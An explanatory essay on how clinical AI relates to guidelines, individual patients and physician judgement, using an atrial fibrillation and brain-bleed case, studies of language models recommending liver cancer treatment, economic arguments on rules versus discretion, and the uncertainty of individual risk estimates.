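# AI in clinical decisions: general rules, individual patients, physician judgement and shared responsibility

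## Guidelines, individual patients and the roles AI can take

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps to diagnose illness, predict its course or choose a treatment, and that sometimes acts on its own results. The medical knowledge behind it comes mostly from studies of groups of patients. Professional bodies turn the findings into guidelines, which are published general rules on what to do for patients who share certain features. But physicians treat individuals, who may differ from the groups studied in ways that matter. Physicians have long argued over how closely to follow guidelines in such cases. AI adds the questions of how much of the physician's role a machine should take on and who is responsible for a decision to which physician, patient and machine all contributed.

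A woman of 77 has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can send blood clots to the brain. The standard treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood clot less readily. But she had a bleed in the brain five months ago, and the drug that would lower her risk of a stroke from a clot could cause another bleed. The large trials that made anticoagulants standard excluded people with her history, according to *New findings call for individualized stroke prevention after brain bleed* (2026) from PHRI, a Canadian research institute whose scientists have since run a trial in such patients. Between 10% and 35% of people who survive a brain bleed have atrial fibrillation, according to the review *Atrial fibrillation in stroke patients*.

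The rule for atrial fibrillation therefore does not settle what to do for her. A more specific rule could cover patients with both conditions, but the next patient may also have failing kidneys, or fear another bleed more than anything else. At some point somebody has to exercise clinical judgement, which means deciding what a general rule or estimate implies for a particular patient, including whether it applies at all.

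### How trials of groups become guidelines

Guidelines usually start from randomised trials. Researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, so that age, severity and anything else that might affect the outcome are spread roughly evenly across both groups. If one group then does better, the treatment is the likely reason. The result is an average for the people in the trial. It does not show which of them the treatment helped, and it applies to other people only if they would respond in much the same way.

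Reviewers next gather and appraise all the studies on a question (a systematic review), and a panel weighs the benefits and harms of each option. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) includes both steps in its definition of a guideline. It also recommends including patients on the panels and rating the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation.

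Many panels rate their recommendations with a scheme called GRADE, which distinguishes strong recommendations from conditional ones. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* of chronic lung transplant failure describes a strong recommendation as one that all or almost all informed people would follow. Most informed people would also follow a conditional recommendation, but a substantial number would not, and the clinician should take time to learn which choice fits the patient's values. Most GRADE recommendations are conditional, according to Vitale, Guyatt and colleagues (2026) in *Personalised decision-making in hepatocellular carcinoma*. Much of the guideline literature, read as its writers intended, therefore already leaves the decision to the physician and patient.

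In practice, clinicians and insurers have often treated a recommendation for a group as a rule for each of its members, as Vitale and colleagues describe. Their example is liver cancer, where guidelines long tied treatment to the stage of the tumour. For nearly two decades the standard treatment at the intermediate stage was chemoembolisation, which delivers chemotherapy through the tumour's artery and then blocks the artery. Patients who were fit for surgery received the same treatment as those who were not. Yet in a single-centre randomised trial of 173 patients at that stage, three-year survival was 51.5% with surgery and 18.1% with chemoembolisation.

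In the brain bleed case, the problem starts earlier, with who entered the trials. *A Digital Tool for Clinical Evidence–Driven Guideline Development* cites a review of 305 trials, half of which excluded more than three-quarters of the people who had the condition under study. Evidence on patients with several illnesses is "usually absent", according to the Institute of Medicine committee, and guideline panels seldom compensate for the gap. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* examined 12 UK national guidelines and found that their drug recommendations rarely accounted for a patient's other illnesses or medications. Its caution that hypothetical patients with a carefully chosen set of illnesses probably overstate the problem also applies to the case above. Conflicts between a recommended drug and a second illness were fairly uncommon in those guidelines, except for patients with chronic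 kidney disease.

The early advocates of evidence-based medicine recognised that general evidence may not apply to an individual patient. Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Evidence based medicine*, defined the practice as "the conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in the care of individual patients. It meant combining research with clinical expertise, which included skill in diagnosis and in finding out a patient's predicament and preferences. They replied to critics who feared cookbook medicine that clinicians use their expertise to decide whether the evidence, or a guideline, applies to the patient at all. They also criticised physicians who neglected research. Keeping up with general medicine would have meant reading 19 articles a day, every day of the year, but British consultants reported reading for well under an hour a week.

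Software can clearly help physicians read the research, but it is less clear how it should help them combine that research with the other parts of a good decision. The 1996 definition of evidence-based medicine lists those parts but gives no method for combining them. If trials favour a drug and the physician's experience suggests otherwise, the instruction to integrate the two does not settle which should take priority.

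### Four questions inside one decision

A clinical decision is easier to discuss when it is split into four questions: what is wrong, what would happen under each option, which outcomes matter to this patient, and who decides.

"Atrial fibrillation and a previous bleed" does not fully describe the woman's condition. *Not All Brain Bleeds Are Equal* (Abdul Rehman, Zeeshan and colleagues, 2026) compares two survivors with similar scores for stroke risk. One is 68 and bled once, deep in the brain, while their blood pressure was uncontrolled. The other is 80 and bled nearer the surface, and scans suggest cerebral amyloid angiopathy, a lasting disease of the brain's blood vessels. Physicians can lower blood pressure but cannot do the same for the vessel disease, so the two patients probably face different risks even though both are recorded as having had "a previous bleed".

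The evidence for predicting what would happen with and without the drug is mixed. Veltkamp, Korompoki and colleagues (2025), in *Direct oral anticoagulants versus no anticoagulation for the prevention of stroke*, randomised 319 survivors of a brain bleed to a modern anticoagulant or to none. The rate of strokes from clots was 0.83 per 100 patients per year on the drug and 8.60 without it. The rate of new brain bleeds was 5.00 on the drug and 0.82 without it. On those figures, the drug prevents more strokes than it causes.

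PHRI's own trial, ENRICH-AF, was larger and had worse results. It followed 948 patients for an average of 28 months. AlphaGalileo's *Safer stroke prevention strategies are needed for patients with atrial fibrillation* (2026) reports that 11.8% of patients on the anticoagulant edoxaban had a stroke of either kind or a clot elsewhere in the body, compared with 12.8% of the others. Major bleeding occurred in 11.6% of patients on edoxaban and 5.2% of the others.

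In October 2026, Paula Tiili and colleagues in Helsinki published a study of 1,502 patients in medical registries, in which the newer anticoagulants were associated with fewer strokes caused by clots and no increase in brain bleeds. But physicians had chosen who got the drugs, so treatment was not randomised. According to HealthDay's *DOACs Beneficial for Patients With A-Fib and Prior Intracranial Bleeding* (2026), the one-year risk of death from other causes was 14.7% without an anticoagulant and 4.7% with a newer one, even after statistical adjustment. The randomised trials deserve more weight, because this gap is suspiciously large and suggests that the frailer patients were not given the drugs.

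Brain scans might improve the prediction for one person, though not by much yet. *Neuroimaging Markers Associated With Recurrent Stroke in Intracerebral Hemorrhage and Atrial Fibrillation* examined scans from the trial by Veltkamp and colleagues. Patients with cortical superficial siderosis, deposits of old blood on the brain's surface, had 7.7 times the hazard of another bleed. The location of the first bleed made no detectable difference, but only 13 patients had a second bleed, too few to rule out an effect. In ENRICH-AF, however, the safety board had stopped the enrolment of patients with certain bleeds near the brain's surface because too many of those on edoxaban bled again.

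Even perfect predictions would leave open which outcomes matter most to her. On the rates that Veltkamp and colleagues found, treating 100 such patients for a year prevents about 7.8 clot strokes and causes about 4.2 brain bleeds. Suppose she regards a brain bleed as *w* times as bad as a clot stroke. Counting nothing else, the drug is the better choice for her when

7.8 > 4.2 × *w*,

that is, when *w* is below about 1.9. Around 40% of people with a brain bleed die within a month, by the figures in *Atrial fibrillation in stroke patients*, so a weight above 1.9 would not be eccentric. Someone who fears disability more than death might well set it lower. The trial was small and its rates are uncertain, so the threshold could move a good deal. More data would pin it down, but no amount of data supplies *w*.

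A physician also cannot always get *w* by asking. *What is Clinical Medicine?*, by the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe on the Blog of the APA, retells the case of Diane, a patient with leukaemia who declined treatment that offered a 25% chance of survival. Her physician, Quill, had known her for years and expected her to change her mind. He came to see the refusal as right for her only after several meetings. Ben-Moshe uses the case to argue against a once popular model in which the physician supplies facts and the patient supplies values, because patients do not always have fixed values and physicians cannot avoid making value judgements.

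Who decides is a separate question. Diane made her own decision after long discussion with someone who knew her. In other cases, the decider could be a physician whose advice the patient simply accepts, or a machine that the hospital has authorised to act.

### Content and authority

An AI system could play three roles in the woman's care. It could apply the guideline by matching her record to the published rule and returning the recommendation that follows. It could tailor the guideline, changing the general recommendation to fit her condition, circumstances or values, which many writers call personalisation. Or it could replace the physician's decision with its own.

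Applying guidelines and tailoring advice to individual patients differ in the content of the advice, while replacing the physician is about authority, whatever the advice contains. The three roles therefore do not lie on a single scale from modest to ambitious. Recent writing tends to address either content or authority. On content, Thirunavukarasu (2026), in *Can generative artificial intelligence enhance evidence-based and personalized medicine?*, asks whether AI should follow guidelines rigidly, individualise, or do something in between. On authority, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How generative AI reconfigure clinician–AI and clinician–patient relationships*, consider AI as a tool that prompts the clinician, as a collaborator in the reasoning and as an authorised decision-maker.

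The main distinction in authority is between decision support and autonomous clinical AI. Decision support gives a physician information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the physician. Autonomous clinical AI makes and carries out a clinical decision without a physician's approval. Both can involve either kind of content, as the woman's case shows.

| | Decision support | Autonomous clinical AI |
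|---|---|---|
| Applies the guideline | The software flags atrial fibrillation without an anticoagulant. The physician sees the bleed in her history and holds off. | The software prescribes an anticoagulant to everyone above a set stroke risk, including her. |
| Tailors | The software estimates both risks from her scans and history and suggests a choice. The physician discusses it with her. | The software makes the same estimate, asks what she fears most, and issues or withholds the prescription itself. |

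Some autonomous AI systems already follow rigid rules, although the word "autonomous" suggests something more sophisticated. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a screening result without a clinician also reading the image. Under a fixed rule, the patient is then either referred to a specialist or screened again in a year. Applying this rule does not require information about what the patient values.

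Someone choosing a system therefore has to assess its advice separately from how much authority to give it. A hospital may have good evidence that a model's tailored advice is sound but none that patients do well when nobody checks that advice. People disagree about whether AI should ever act alone, and the answer also affects who is liable for harm.

Patients now commonly ask chatbots directly about their symptoms and treatment plans, as Shen and colleagues note, and this use fits neither term. If the woman asks a chatbot about her tablets and then stops taking them, the software has neither advised a physician nor carried out a decision. She made the decision herself, and her physician may not know about it.

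### Systems in use in 2026

The simplest systems are risk scores, some of which need no AI. Physicians estimate the risk of a stroke caused by a clot with CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, blood vessel disease and female sex, and two each for a previous stroke and for being 75 or older. A 77-year-old woman with high blood pressure has at least four points. A second score, HAS-BLED, estimates the risk of major bleeding. Age, high blood pressure and a previous stroke can add points to both scores, so the patients who would benefit most from an anticoagulant are often also the most likely to bleed. Neither score is enough to decide whether the benefit outweighs the risk. Abdul Rehman and colleagues object that bleeding scores also poorly capture vulnerabilities in the brain itself.

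Machine learning extends the same idea to whole health records. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using Artificial Intelligence in Guideline Development and Implementation* (Chehab, Yao and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model that predicts deaths and readmissions from hospital records. It also describes an algorithm from the company Optum that used the cost of past care to estimate how ill people were. Because Black patients tended to incur lower costs, the algorithm ranked them as needing less help than healthier white patients.

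Image readers take a scan or photograph and return a finding, such as a probable bleed. They mostly help with diagnosis. A program that reliably spotted siderosis on the woman's scan would improve the estimate of her bleeding risk, but it would not settle which treatment to choose.

Language models, which read and write ordinary text, can handle a wider range of tasks. A physician can ask one for a diagnosis, a forecast or a treatment plan, and can describe the patient's wishes in the same message. Shen and colleagues report that hospitals run such models inside their own information systems and that clinicians also use general chatbots. The medical literature that models learn from consists largely of studies of groups, and Thirunavukarasu suggests that they may need large collections of individual case narratives before they can support individual decisions well. He discusses a study by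 Yang and colleagues of 13,614 people with liver cancer, in which three language models followed the guidelines more closely than the physicians did and gave less weight to each patient's liver function.

Agents are language models that can take actions, such as opening a record, booking a scan or sending a prescription. An agent that drafts an order and waits for a physician's approval is still decision support. Without the approval step, it becomes autonomous clinical AI, even though the model and its advice are the same. An agent's place on the scale of authority therefore depends on the permissions the hospital grants it, which the hospital can change quickly.

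## Should the AI follow the guideline or depart from it?

A hospital that has decided how much authority to give an AI system must still decide what kind of advice it wants from it. Thirunavukarasu described the options as a model that can "regurgitate guidelines with perfect recall", one that imitates a physician's judgement of the individual case, or something in between.

The choice also affects how to test a model. Guidelines are convenient to test against, but a model can match them perfectly and still give poor advice to every patient whom an expert would have treated differently. Scoring the model against what physicians actually did instead rewards it for copying their mistakes. Thirunavukarasu therefore wants developers to state what a system is for before they choose a benchmark.

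Thirunavukarasu sees a case both for following guidelines and for departing from them. Models handle large volumes of text well and may come to appraise the medical literature better than any person could, which favours evidence-based rules. But good practice also depends on local resources, staff skills and the patient's values. Models can learn little about these from studies of groups, so Thirunavukarasu suggests that clinicians publish more accounts of how they reached decisions about individual patients, with the patients' consent.

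A model could learn from more case reports how physicians depart from guidelines, but not whether departing helped the patients. It might therefore pick up good judgement or just local habit. The case for tailoring advice to individual patients depends on evidence that departures help.

### A test on 13,614 people with liver cancer

Thirunavukarasu was commenting on an attempt to get such evidence from survival records. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took the records of 13,614 patients from a national Korean registry of people diagnosed with liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. They gave the records to three language models, ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, and asked each model for the single best treatment for each patient.

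The patients had received their treatment years earlier, so no physician acted on the models' advice. The researchers could only compare the survival of patients whose actual treatment matched a model's choice with that of patients whose treatment differed. The actual treatment matched ChatGPT's choice in 31.1% of cases, Gemini's in 32.7% and Claude's in 26.8%.

The table gives hazard ratios, which compare the death rate of patients whose treatment matched the model's choice with that of the other patients, after adjustment for other recorded characteristics. A ratio below 1 means that the patients whose treatment matched died at a lower rate.

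| Stage of cancer | Patients | ChatGPT 4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (A) | 4,064 | 0.743 | 0.902 | 0.849 |
| Intermediate (B) | 5,265 | 1.008 | 1.150 | 1.058 |
| Advanced (C) | 4,285 | 1.650 | 1.586 | 1.483 |

In early disease, patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's choice died at about three-quarters of the rate of other patients, but in advanced disease their death rate was 65% higher. In intermediate disease, Gemini was the only model for which death rates clearly differed between patients whose treatment matched its choice and those whose treatment didn't.

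The two groups of patients differed in how ill they were, and the group that was sicker at the early stage was less sick at the late stage. The results therefore don't establish that the models were right about simple early cases and the physicians about complicated late ones.

In early disease, ChatGPT usually recommended surgery, including for 843 patients who had received chemoembolisation and 839 whose physicians had destroyed the tumour with heat. Patients whose treatment differed from its advice had weaker livers on average. Their level of albumin, a protein the liver makes, was 3.78 grams per decilitre, compared with 4.08 in patients whose treatment matched the advice. Physicians seem to have avoided surgery when the liver might not withstand it, and people with weak livers tend to die sooner whatever treatment they get.

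In advanced disease, patients whose physicians departed from ChatGPT's choice were healthier than those whose treatment matched it. Their livers worked better, and the cancer had spread beyond the liver in 23.7% of them, compared with 62.4% of the matched group. So patients whose treatment matched the model's choice were the healthier group in early disease but the sicker group in advanced disease, which could produce the reversal even if the models' choices were no better or worse than the physicians'.

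Statisticians call this confounding. Something that influences the choice of treatment also influences survival, so a comparison of survival mixes the two effects. Yang and colleagues tried to remove it by reweighting the groups until their recorded characteristics balanced. The pattern remained, with ratios for ChatGPT of 0.847 in early disease and 1.513 in advanced disease. But reweighting can balance only what the registry recorded, and it did not record where in the liver a tumour lay, how close it was to major blood vessels, whether a surgeon could remove it or what the patient preferred. The physicians could consider these factors, but the models could not. The registry also listed the treatment patients received rather than the one their physicians advised, so a patient who refused surgery counted as a disagreement between physician and model.

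The study is also weak evidence on whether language models are rigid by nature, because the researchers attached the guidelines in force when each patient fell ill and told the models to base their choices on them. Across all stages, the most common disagreement was a model recommending chemoembolisation for a patient who had received surgery. Chemoembolisation was long the standard treatment at the intermediate stage, so a model that followed its instructions would often have recommended it.

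A trial that randomly assigned patients to AI-led or physician-led treatment would avoid the confounding, but Thirunavukarasu considers such a trial ethically infeasible at present.

### Newer models and systems that look up the guideline

Yang and colleagues tested three models in March 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them all. Later studies are much smaller, but some gave the models fuller information.

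Masthoff, Zipser and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification*, gave OpenAI's models the clinical, laboratory and radiology reports of 106 patients at a German hospital. An expert panel set the reference answers. GPT-4 suggested the correct treatment for 45.3% of patients with a short prompt. GPT-5.4, tested in April 2026, was correct for 69.8% with the short prompt and 72.6% with a longer one. Counting acceptable alternatives raised its scores to 83.0% and 86.8%. An older model, o3, had the highest share of correct answers, 84.0% with the long prompt, though the difference from GPT-5.4 was not statistically significant.

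The hospital's tumour board, the specialists who decide on treatment together, also made mistakes by the panel's standard. In 10% to 13% of cases, GPT-5.4 suggested a correct or acceptable treatment when the board had not. Masthoff and colleagues think the board had probably missed information in the patient's record. But the panel worked from a guideline's staging system, so some of these errors may have been deliberate departures from the guideline.

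Models released within weeks of each other can differ widely in how often they agree with doctors. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, Palzer, Genchev and colleagues (2026) compared two models with the tumour board at another German hospital. Among 50 patients with the same type of liver cancer, GPT-5.4 agreed with the board in 66% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38%. Claude requested further tests before deciding in 17 of the 50. GPT-5.4 tended to recommend treating the tumour directly where the board planned a sequence of treatments leading to a transplant. Palzer and colleagues caution that a recommendation is not necessarily correct because it matches the board's. A request for another scan counts as a disagreement even when the scan would be sensible.

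Developers can also have the software look up the guideline, so that the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the case and adds them to the model's prompt. Celsa, Giuffrè and colleagues (2025), in *PHENO-RAG*, built such a system for liver cancer and tested it on 489 clinical reports from 424 patients in Palermo. The system extracts facts such as tumour size and liver scores from a physician's notes, then retrieves the relevant guideline text, gives the model some example cases and prompts it for a recommendation.

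With the best of eight models, the system's choice matched the treatment the patient had received in 86.5% of cases. Organised facts, example cases and guideline text each improved accuracy when added. The system already falls somewhere between Thirunavukarasu's two extremes, since the model receives both the rule and examples of decisions.

The system did worst at predicting which cases should go to a team of specialists, matching the hospital's practice only 66.9% of the time. Referral is a rough sign that a case is too complicated for a standard answer. If the result holds elsewhere, such systems are more reliable at applying a rule than at detecting when it is not enough. Celsa and colleagues recommend using these predictions to prioritise cases, while people still decide on referral.

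### The economic argument for rules and for discretion

None of these studies shows whether patients would have done better under the model's choice. Economists have instead worked out when departing from a rule should help.

The economist Charles Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, starts with an ideal physician who wants what is best for each patient and predicts outcomes correctly. This physician knows more about the patient than the facts the guideline uses. Requiring the physician to follow the guideline cannot improve care, because the physician would already choose the guideline's treatment whenever it was best. It can worsen care when one of the additional facts means a different treatment would be better.

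His example is breast cancer screening. A widely used American guideline recommends routine screening for women whose predicted risk of invasive cancer over the next five years is below 1.7%, and a more aggressive approach for women above that threshold. The tool that predicts the risk counts how many of a woman's mother, sisters and daughters have had breast cancer, but not how many sisters and daughters she has. A woman whose only sister had breast cancer therefore gets the same count as a woman with one affected sister out of five. The tool also leaves out aunts, grandmothers and heavy drinking, all of which a physician can ask about.

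Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, calculate the value of this additional information as the share of patients for whom a different treatment is better, multiplied by those patients' average gain from it. If few patients are exceptions, or the exceptions gain little, even perfect discretion adds little to the rule.

Real physicians do not predict perfectly. Manski cites a 1989 review by the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl, which found that statistical formulas consistently predicted better than clinicians did. Giving clinicians information that the formula lacked often did not narrow the gap. This is the strongest evidence for rules, but Manski points out that it covers only part of a clinical decision. The studies compared predictions, mostly yes-or-no ones, and did not test how well clinicians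 judge probabilities or patients' preferences.

He concludes that the choice is between two imperfect systems. A guideline leaves out relevant facts, while a physician sees more of them but may use them badly. In Manski and Sheshinski's model, the rule does better when physicians too rarely choose the right treatment for their patients. They add that policymakers seldom have the information to tell whether this is the case. The same argument applies to a tailoring model, which takes in more facts than the guideline but may also use them badly.

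Guidelines can themselves be flawed, because they inherit the conventions of medical statistics. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (Manski, 2026) criticises the usual test of whether a new treatment is better than the old one. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, but a 10% to 20% chance of rejecting one that is better. The test also ignores how much patients lose from each kind of mistake. A guideline based on it can therefore keep an older treatment even when the evidence leans towards the new one. Researchers also often report results only for groups large enough to pass the test. A guideline may then treat a small group like everyone else only because nobody published separate figures for it.

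### Do physicians' departures help patients?

The best-known attempt to answer this question with data concerns anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation, the treatment at issue for the 77-year-old woman. The study has two published versions with nearly opposite messages.

*Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) used physicians' notes to identify when each physician began to mention the guideline. Physicians then followed it more often, but still far from always. The paper also applied machine learning to eight randomised trials to estimate which patients the drugs helped most. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the departures from the guideline. The paper estimates that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes.

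The revised analysis, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025), gives much more weight to bleeding. The guideline used CHADS₂, an older version of the stroke score CHA₂DS₂-VASc, and gave physicians no explicit guidance on using bleeding risk. Among about 112,000 American veterans with atrial fibrillation, the patients the drug protected most from strokes also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding. The veterans' average risk of bleeding without the drug was 5.0%, nearly twice the 2.7% in the trials.

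The trials could not reliably show which patients bled because of the drug, so Abaluck and colleagues considered two assumptions about its harm. If the harm is unrelated to the drug's benefit, none of the physicians in their simulation did better than the guideline. If the harm is proportional to a patient's existing risk of bleeding, more than 90% of them did. In that case, following the score strictly could be worse than choosing patients for the drug at random, because it means giving the drug to the people most likely to bleed.

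The trials did not establish whether these physicians were careless or wise, so the 24% figure should not be quoted alone. The physicians appeared to weigh the risk of bleeding against the risk of stroke, which is sensible, but the data do not show that they weighed them correctly. The study also concerned warfarin, an older anticoagulant, so its figures may not apply to newer ones.

When the average effect of a treatment is well established, the data can bound how often physicians' discretion succeeds. In *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, Shahn and Stensrud (2026) compare three averages for the same population: the outcome if everyone gets the treatment, the outcome if nobody does, and the outcome under usual care, where physicians choose. If usual care gives the best result, physicians' discretion helps on average. The case is harder when usual care gives a better average outcome than treating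 nobody but a worse one than treating everyone.

Suppose that 25 more patients in 100 do well if everyone gets the treatment than if nobody does, but that under usual care only 5 more do well than if nobody is treated. Suppose also that no physician gets worse results than treating nobody would. If a share *s* of consultations are with physicians who do at least as well as treating everyone, those physicians contribute at least 25*s* to the average gain. The average gain is 5, so *s* is at most 5/25, or 20%. A patient whose physician advises against the treatment should therefore want a good reason.

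Discretion is easier to defend when the average benefit is smaller. If treating everyone gains 5 patients in 100 and usual care gains 3, as many as 60% of consultations could be with physicians who do at least as well as the rule. These shares are upper limits, and the true ones may be much lower. The calculation also assumes that physicians who treat more readily do not see systematically different patients. It leaves out how sure a physician is about a particular case, so physicians who rarely depart from the rule may deserve more trust when they do.

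Shahn and Stensrud note that researchers could estimate an identified physician's results directly if they had enough of that physician's decisions. This should be easier for software, since a hospital can run the same model on thousands of patients. Those results would no longer be a reliable guide once the developer changed the model.

### How accurate tailoring has to be

An invented example shows how accurate a tailoring system must be before it improves on a rule. A treatment saves 10 more lives per 100 patients among those without a certain hidden factor. Among patients with the factor, it costs 10 lives per 100. The factor is present in 30% of patients. Compared with treating nobody, a rule of treating everyone gains

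0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 lives per 100 patients.

Now suppose an AI system predicts who has the factor and recommends treatment only for the others. It is right with probability *q*, whether or not the patient has the factor. It gains lives among the patients without the factor whom it identifies correctly, and loses lives among those with the factor whom it misses:

0.7 × 10 × *q* − 0.3 × 10 × (1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 3.

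This exceeds 4 only when *q* is above 70%. A perfect system would gain 7 lives per 100, three more than the rule. In Manski and Sheshinski's formula, those three lives are the value of the additional information (30% of patients times 10 lives per 100). A system that is right 65% of the time does better than a coin toss but gains only 3.5 lives per 100, so replacing the rule with it would cause one more death for every 200 patients.

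The threshold is 70% because treating everyone is the right choice for 70% of patients. If only 10% of patients had the factor, tailoring would need to be more than 90% accurate, and if half had it, more than 50%. The threshold also depends on how much the treatment helps or harms patients. If the treatment caused 30 more deaths per 100 patients with the factor, the best simple rule would be to treat nobody, and tailoring would beat that rule at any accuracy above about 56%.

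An AI system could follow the rule by default and depart from it only for the patients it is most confident about. Suppose it advises against treatment for 10 patients in 100 and is right about 8 of them. The other 90 still get the treatment, and the total gain is 4.6 lives, which is more than from following the rule for everyone. When the stakes are equal, a departure is worthwhile whenever the patient is more likely than not to have the factor. A system that is too inaccurate to decide every case could still be useful for picking out exceptions, provided that its confidence reliably indicates when it is right.

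### When to prefer each design

The guideline should be the default when large trials included patients like this one and found a substantial average benefit, because a departure would have to improve on a treatment already shown to work well. Weak evidence weakens the case for the guideline, but it does not automatically favour tailoring treatment to the patient, because a model may have little relevant data to learn from. In the anticoagulant study, treatment rules designed to be optimal under one assumption about bleeding could do worse than random treatment if the other assumption was true. For patients the trials excluded, such as the woman with the brain bleed, an AI system should report that the trial evidence does not cover them and leave the choice to the patient and physician.

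**Variation between patients.** Tailoring has more to offer when a treatment helps some patients much more than others, or harms some of them. It also needs measurements that can tell those patients apart. Guidelines for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, leave a good deal open, including how much fluid to give and when to start drugs that raise blood pressure. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, interviewed intensive care teams and watched 25 physicians work through difficult sepsis cases with several kinds of AI information. Specialists gain little from software that repeats a rule they already know, and the researchers recommend concentrating AI support on tasks where practice varies and physicians have most discretion.

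**Access to physicians.** Thirunavukarasu thinks that where physicians are scarce, it can be desirable for AI to give recommendations that people will act on. Where physicians are available and responsible for the care, he would rather have it summarise records and find the relevant guideline. An AI system can be worth using at a lower standard during a shortage, because the alternative may be no treatment. In the invented example, tailored advice beats no treatment once it is more than 30% accurate. But following the guideline saves more lives until accuracy passes 70%, so a shortage of physicians is not in itself a reason to tailor advice. If anything, a shortage favours the guideline, since fewer people can catch a mistaken departure from it.

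A physician can check a guideline recommendation against the published text, especially if the software displays the passage it used, but must still confirm that the facts about the patient are right and that the passage applies. A recommendation tailored to the patient is harder to check, because one patient's outcome cannot show whether the estimate behind it was correct. A hospital can judge such estimates only over many patients, so it should record every departure from the guideline and its outcome. When the system suggests a departure, it should show the physician what the guideline recommends, which fact about the patient led it to suggest something else, and what evidence links that fact to a different result. Without all three, the physician has little basis for preferring the system's advice to the guideline.

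## Does a tailored recommendation fit this patient?

A tailoring system usually backs its advice with a number, such as a 12% chance of another brain bleed within a year. The software calculates this number from other people's records, though it is easy to mistake it for a measurement of the patient, like a blood pressure reading. How well the number fits the patient depends on who those people were and how the software combined their data.

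### Where a personal estimate comes from

Developers build a prediction model by adjusting it until its average error is small across past patients whose outcomes are known. For a new patient, the model estimates how often the outcome occurred among people with similar recorded features. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest how a physician might explain a 30% risk of dying within five years: of 100 people with the same characteristics as the patient, the model predicts that 30 will die and 70 will be alive. Nobody knows which group the patient will be in.

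A tailored estimate is therefore a narrower general rule. A guideline may cover everyone with atrial fibrillation, while a model's estimate covers women in their late seventies who have atrial fibrillation and have survived a brain bleed. The narrower rule is usually more relevant, but it can use only what somebody recorded. Tailored estimates are part of what Igoumenidis and Velonaki (2026), in *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship*, call precision medicine, which fits treatment to a clinical profile and leaves the patient's values to be considered separately.

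Narrowing the rule also runs into what philosophers call the reference class problem. Every patient belongs to many groups with different risks, and the statistics give no basis for choosing one of those risks as the patient's own. The 77-year-old woman belongs to the groups of all brain bleed survivors, women, people over 75 and people five months past a bleed. She may also belong to the smaller group of survivors with siderosis, who were far more likely to bleed again in the trial by Veltkamp and colleagues.

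The usual advice is to pick the narrowest group with enough data. But 20 yes-or-no features define more than a million possible groups, so most narrow groups contain nobody. Models deal with the empty groups by making assumptions. Logistic regression, the traditional method, normally assumes that each feature multiplies the odds of the outcome by a fixed amount, whatever the patient's other features. This lets it combine the effect of siderosis, estimated from some patients, with the effect of age, estimated from others. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts patients into groups and bases its prediction on the outcomes in each group. Both methods are reasonable, but they can give the same patient quite different risks.

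### Equally accurate models that disagree about one patient

Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, measured the differences between five models. They used data from 6,087 people with a suspected deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in the leg), of whom 1,146 had one. Each model used the same six facts: age, sex, a blood test, cancer, any earlier clot, and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely. They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with a clot than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They also applied a common threshold, treating a risk of 2% or more as a possible clot.

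| Model | AUC | Risk given to patient 195 | Clots flagged at the 2% threshold | Patients without a clot correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 1.1% | 98% | 31% |
| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 2.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 1.2% | 82% | 75% |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0% | 81% | 81% |

Patient 195 is above the threshold on two models and below it on three. For patient 1142, the random forest estimates a risk of 3% and the neural network estimates 37%. The AUC does not reflect these differences because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Two of the models put every patient above 2%, which makes them useless at that threshold, yet their AUCs are similar to those of the other models.

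Poor calibration explains part of the disagreement. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10% have the condition. The random forest and the support vector machine were poorly calibrated over parts of the range. The logistic regression and the neural network were both well calibrated, yet at the 2% threshold the regression would have missed roughly 20 people with clots and the neural network roughly 200. The researchers tested the models on the same patients they had used to build them, so all five would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

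Even one method gives different estimates when developers refit it to a different sample of patients. In simulations that Riley and colleagues describe, models built from small samples could give the same person an estimated risk almost anywhere between 0 and 100%. Larger samples narrow the range, but it is often still too wide to ignore. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* (2026) reports that a child with an estimated risk of 20% got estimates from 10% to 30% when the researchers refitted their model to resampled data. They counted any child above 8% as high risk, so the child's category did not change. Disagreement between models matters for a decision only when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

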